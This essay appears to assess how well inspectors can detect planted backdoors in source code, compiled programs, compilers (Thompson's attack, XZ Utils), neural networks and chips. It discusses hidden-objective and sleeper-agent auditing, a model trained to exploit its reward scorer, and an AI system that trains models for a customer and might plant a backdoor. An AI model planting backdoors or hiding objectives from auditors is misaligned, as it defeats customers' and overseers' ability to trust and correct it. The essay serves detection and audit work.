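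Inspectors do worse when they have only the compiled program, which consists of processor instructions without the programmer's names or structure. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) hid fairly obvious backdoors in servers and gave AI agents standard tools for analysing compiled code. The best model found 49% of them. In one case it found the function that ran an attacker's commands but classified this as a normal feature, without checking where the commands came from. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical detector needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, because most software is clean.

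A later table from the same company, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, includes a model that found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. All of these models date from early 2026 or before, so the figures probably understate what the best current models can do.

| Material | Inspector | Planted flaws caught | False alarms on clean material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code changes (Yang and colleagues) | Three AI reviewers | 85–91% | Not measured |
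| Single changes (*Not In My Git Yard*) | Lily | 90% | 0.2% |
| Whole releases (*Not In My Git Yard*) | Lily | 83% | 4.3% |
| Compiled programs (Quesma) | GPT-5.2 Codex | 46% | 0% |
| Compiled programs (Quesma) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the flaws differ in difficulty and some samples are small. Lily's figure for single changes is based on 13 backdoored changes.

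### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

Detecting a flaw helps a customer only if somebody repairs the program. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its models to search for flaws in important software, and reports some of the flaws to open-source projects itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the public figures as of November 2. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had listed 7,349 in its public ledger, of which 5,276 remained after duplicates and withdrawn reports were removed. The maintainers of the affected projects had fixed 217 of these and had received but not yet fixed another 4,866. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the review behind the article, counts nearly 12,000 new findings since September and 15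 new fixes.

These figures leave out some repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that when companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix flaws they find in their own software, the fixes never appear in the ledger. Still, Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as calling the gap between finding and fixing flaws a major challenge.

People also need time to decide which findings are real. As of October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates. Anthropic and outside firms had earlier confirmed more than 90% of 1,752 serious findings, but Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports and rejected 19.

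This backlog helps a maker who has planted a flaw, because one more bug needs little disguise among thousands of unrepaired ordinary ones. A customer buying new software is in a better position than these volunteers, since the customer can insist that the maker repair every plausible flaw before delivery, whether or not anyone can prove that it matters.

### Compilers and the programs they produce

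Reading source code doesn't help if the program that runs doesn't match it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how this could happen in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions, so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. He then made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both alterations to the new compiler. After that, he could remove the alterations from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler.

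None of the three limits prevents an inspector from catching this. David A. Wheeler developed a test called *diverse double-compiling*, which uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from the first step contains different instructions from an honest copy of the suspect compiler but should do the same job, so in the second step it should produce exactly the file that an honest copy would. If the suspect compiler was made by compiling its own source with itself, a difference in the final comparison means something is wrong. If the files match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trap. The method needs compilers that always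 turn the same input into the same output. Rice's theorem doesn't limit this check, because the inspector compares two files, not the behaviour of two programs.

*Reproducible builds* extend this idea to other software. Developers remove sources of accidental variation, such as time stamps, so that anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets an identical file. Independent parties can then confirm that a published program came from the published source. They still have to inspect the source, which includes the scripts and data used in the build.

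The XZ Utils backdoor exploited that last requirement. As Yang and colleagues recount, the attacker made honest contributions for years, then hid encoded data in test files and activated it with a build script that appeared only in the release packages. Rebuilding XZ from the release package would have reproduced the backdoor, but comparing the package with the public code repository would have revealed the extra script. A rule against unclear code therefore has to cover any data that could end up in the program, even files labelled as tests.

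The backdoor worked much like the signed version of the payment program. It let the attacker run commands on a server through OpenSSH, but only if the login attempt carried a command signed with the attacker's private key. The code contained only the matching public key. The signature also covered the server's own identity key, so a recorded attack could not be reused on other servers. An infected server looked normal to everyone else, so they could not identify it by trying to log in.

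Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating slow logins and unexplained memory errors. The signature scheme restricted who could use the backdoor but did not conceal the extra code or the half-second it added to logins. The discovery was still lucky, because a more careful attacker might not have slowed anything down. *Not In My Git Yard* credits luck and manual review for stopping every known attempt of this kind.

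### Neural networks: opaque without anyone hiding anything

A customer can't refuse neural networks for being hard to understand, because nearly all of them are. Training produces billions of weights that nobody chose individually and that researchers can only partly explain. An inspector who fails to understand a network has therefore learned almost nothing about whether its maker is honest.

Part of a model is ordinary code, though. A script defines how the network's layers connect, and a maker can put a backdoor there. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) gave 14 practitioners clean and backdoored versions of such scripts for two models. They had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, then five more after learning a backdoor might be present. The paper describes the sample as too small to give detection rates. But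 these scripts are short, so an inspector can apply the same strict rules as to other source code and even rewrite the script from the published design.

For the weights, the best evidence comes from exercises in which one group plants a problem and another looks for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring system used in its own training. For example, the model had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

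The experiment had only four teams, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. It also doesn't separate how much the weights helped from how much the training data did. The data helped considerably because they included documents describing the scoring errors. A dishonest maker would hand over edited data, so the auditor would need evidence that the data were complete.

Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave an agent the same model. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the results of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to admit to it. Its investigating agent did best with tools that generated many varied questions for the model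 being audited, and tools for examining the model's internals helped less. So access to the weights can matter less than the auditor's skill in using it, at least for behaviour that shows up in ordinary conversation.

Varied test questions will probably never include a rare secret trigger, but inspecting a model's internal signals while it is in use may help. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, studied language models trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. A simple detector reading the models' internal signals ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. The researchers built the detector using only a model's internal signals on a pair of generic questions and answers, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They warned that the training method might have made the behaviour unusually easy to detect.

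None of these exercises involved a maker who used the cryptographic constructions. They provide evidence only about behaviour that nobody has hidden with much skill, and auditors fail fairly often even with that.

### Do the backdoor theorems describe ordinary models?

Some theorists argue that if a maker can give a network a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, then passing every known test doesn't show that a network is clean, and better interpretability tools won't change that. Goldwasser and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about certifying robustness. The Alignment Research Center, whose researchers worked on the game with random triggers, concedes that the result on undetectable backdoors "seems to paint a bleak picture" for detecting deceptive alignment in a finished model.

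The usual objection is that these constructions are contrived, because somebody has to choose a secret key and build the weights or code around it. Ordinary training adjusts weights to improve performance and has no key to hide. ARC agrees that ordinary training is unlikely to produce something as precise as an obfuscated program with a punctured key. But it adds that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since most networks remain obscure despite researchers' efforts. ARC therefore treats the theoretical possibility as a potential practical problem.

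ARC also gives a reason to think that the evidence exists, even if it is hard to extract. The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, and developers usually train larger networks on proportionally more examples. A network with N parameters that misbehaved on much more than one in N inputs would therefore misbehave repeatedly during training, and training would correct it. So any surviving misbehaviour should be rare enough for an inspector with unlimited computing power to win ARC's game. But winning that game depends on a randomly drawn trigger, which a deceptive model wouldn't have.

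A construction shouldn't be dismissed as contrived when the maker is capable and dishonest. The XZ Utils backdoor was contrived too, and someone spent more than two years on it. A firm that trains a suitable kind of network and controls its random numbers could follow the published recipes for planting a backdoor, and the customer would have no efficient way to detect it from the weights. The cryptographic limit therefore applies to audits of such a firm, although so far the white-box proofs cover only narrow classes of network, or networks that the maker has obfuscated.

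The theorems barely apply when developers are trying to find out what they have trained, because the developers have the random numbers, the data and every intermediate version of the model. The model may still be too opaque to audit, but no theorem implies that it will stay that way.

An AI system that trains a model for a customer could be either kind of maker. If it plants a backdoor deliberately, it has to do so through training code, which the customer can demand and read. The customer then needs evidence that this code produced the delivered weights. Repeating the training, or requiring a proof of it, helps provide that evidence.

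### Chips: inspectors can only measure

A chip's design starts as text in a specialised programming language, and inspectors can treat it like other source code. A factory then turns the design into a physical object, and nobody can read that object's full description. White-box access to a chip means photographing and measuring it, so the limit is what the instruments can observe.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a change to a chip that ordinary imaging doesn't show. Manufacturers add traces of other elements (dopants) to silicon to control how each region conducts electricity. Swapping the dopants in a few places can leave a transistor permanently on or off without altering any of the wiring. The researchers applied this to a design based on Intel's random number generator. The altered generator has only 32 unpredictable bits instead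 of 128, so an attacker who knows the change needs at most about four billion guesses.

The alteration exists only in the factory's version, so it doesn't appear in the design files. The chip's built-in self-test doesn't detect it either, because the attacker can choose the fixed values so that the test gives the expected answer. The output also passed standard tests of randomness, because an encryption step scrambles it. A tester who suspected this particular change could still catch it by looking for repeated outputs, which the standard tests don't do. By a rough calculation, only about four billion different outputs are possible, so one must repeat within 69 gigabytes, which would practically never happen with a sound generator.

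That limit moved within a year, when *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants after the inspector strips away the layers above them. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos et al., 2023) compared microscope images of four chips with design files that contained 40 small deliberate discrepancies, and found all but three, which were on the chip with the smallest features. The comparison also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit cells, few enough to check by eye. This method compares visible shapes, so detecting a change to the dopants alone would probably still require the 2014 technique.

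Physical inspection of this kind destroys the chip, so the customer can inspect only a sample and has to assume that the other chips are the same. If a factory altered one chip in 100, an inspector would have to destroy 299 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. If it altered only the few chips going to one particular buyer, sampling from the general supply would miss them.

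Inspectors can test a working chip by comparing its power use or timing with that of a trusted one. But unaltered chips differ slightly from each other, and that variation can hide a small alteration. *A2* (2016) describes an addition about the size of a single logic gate. It stores a little electric charge each time a nearby wire switches, and the charge leaks away unless the wire switches very often in a short time. A program that makes the wire switch this often gains full control of the processor. Ordinary test programs almost never do, so testing would probably miss the addition, as it would any rare trigger, and the inspector has no code to read instead.
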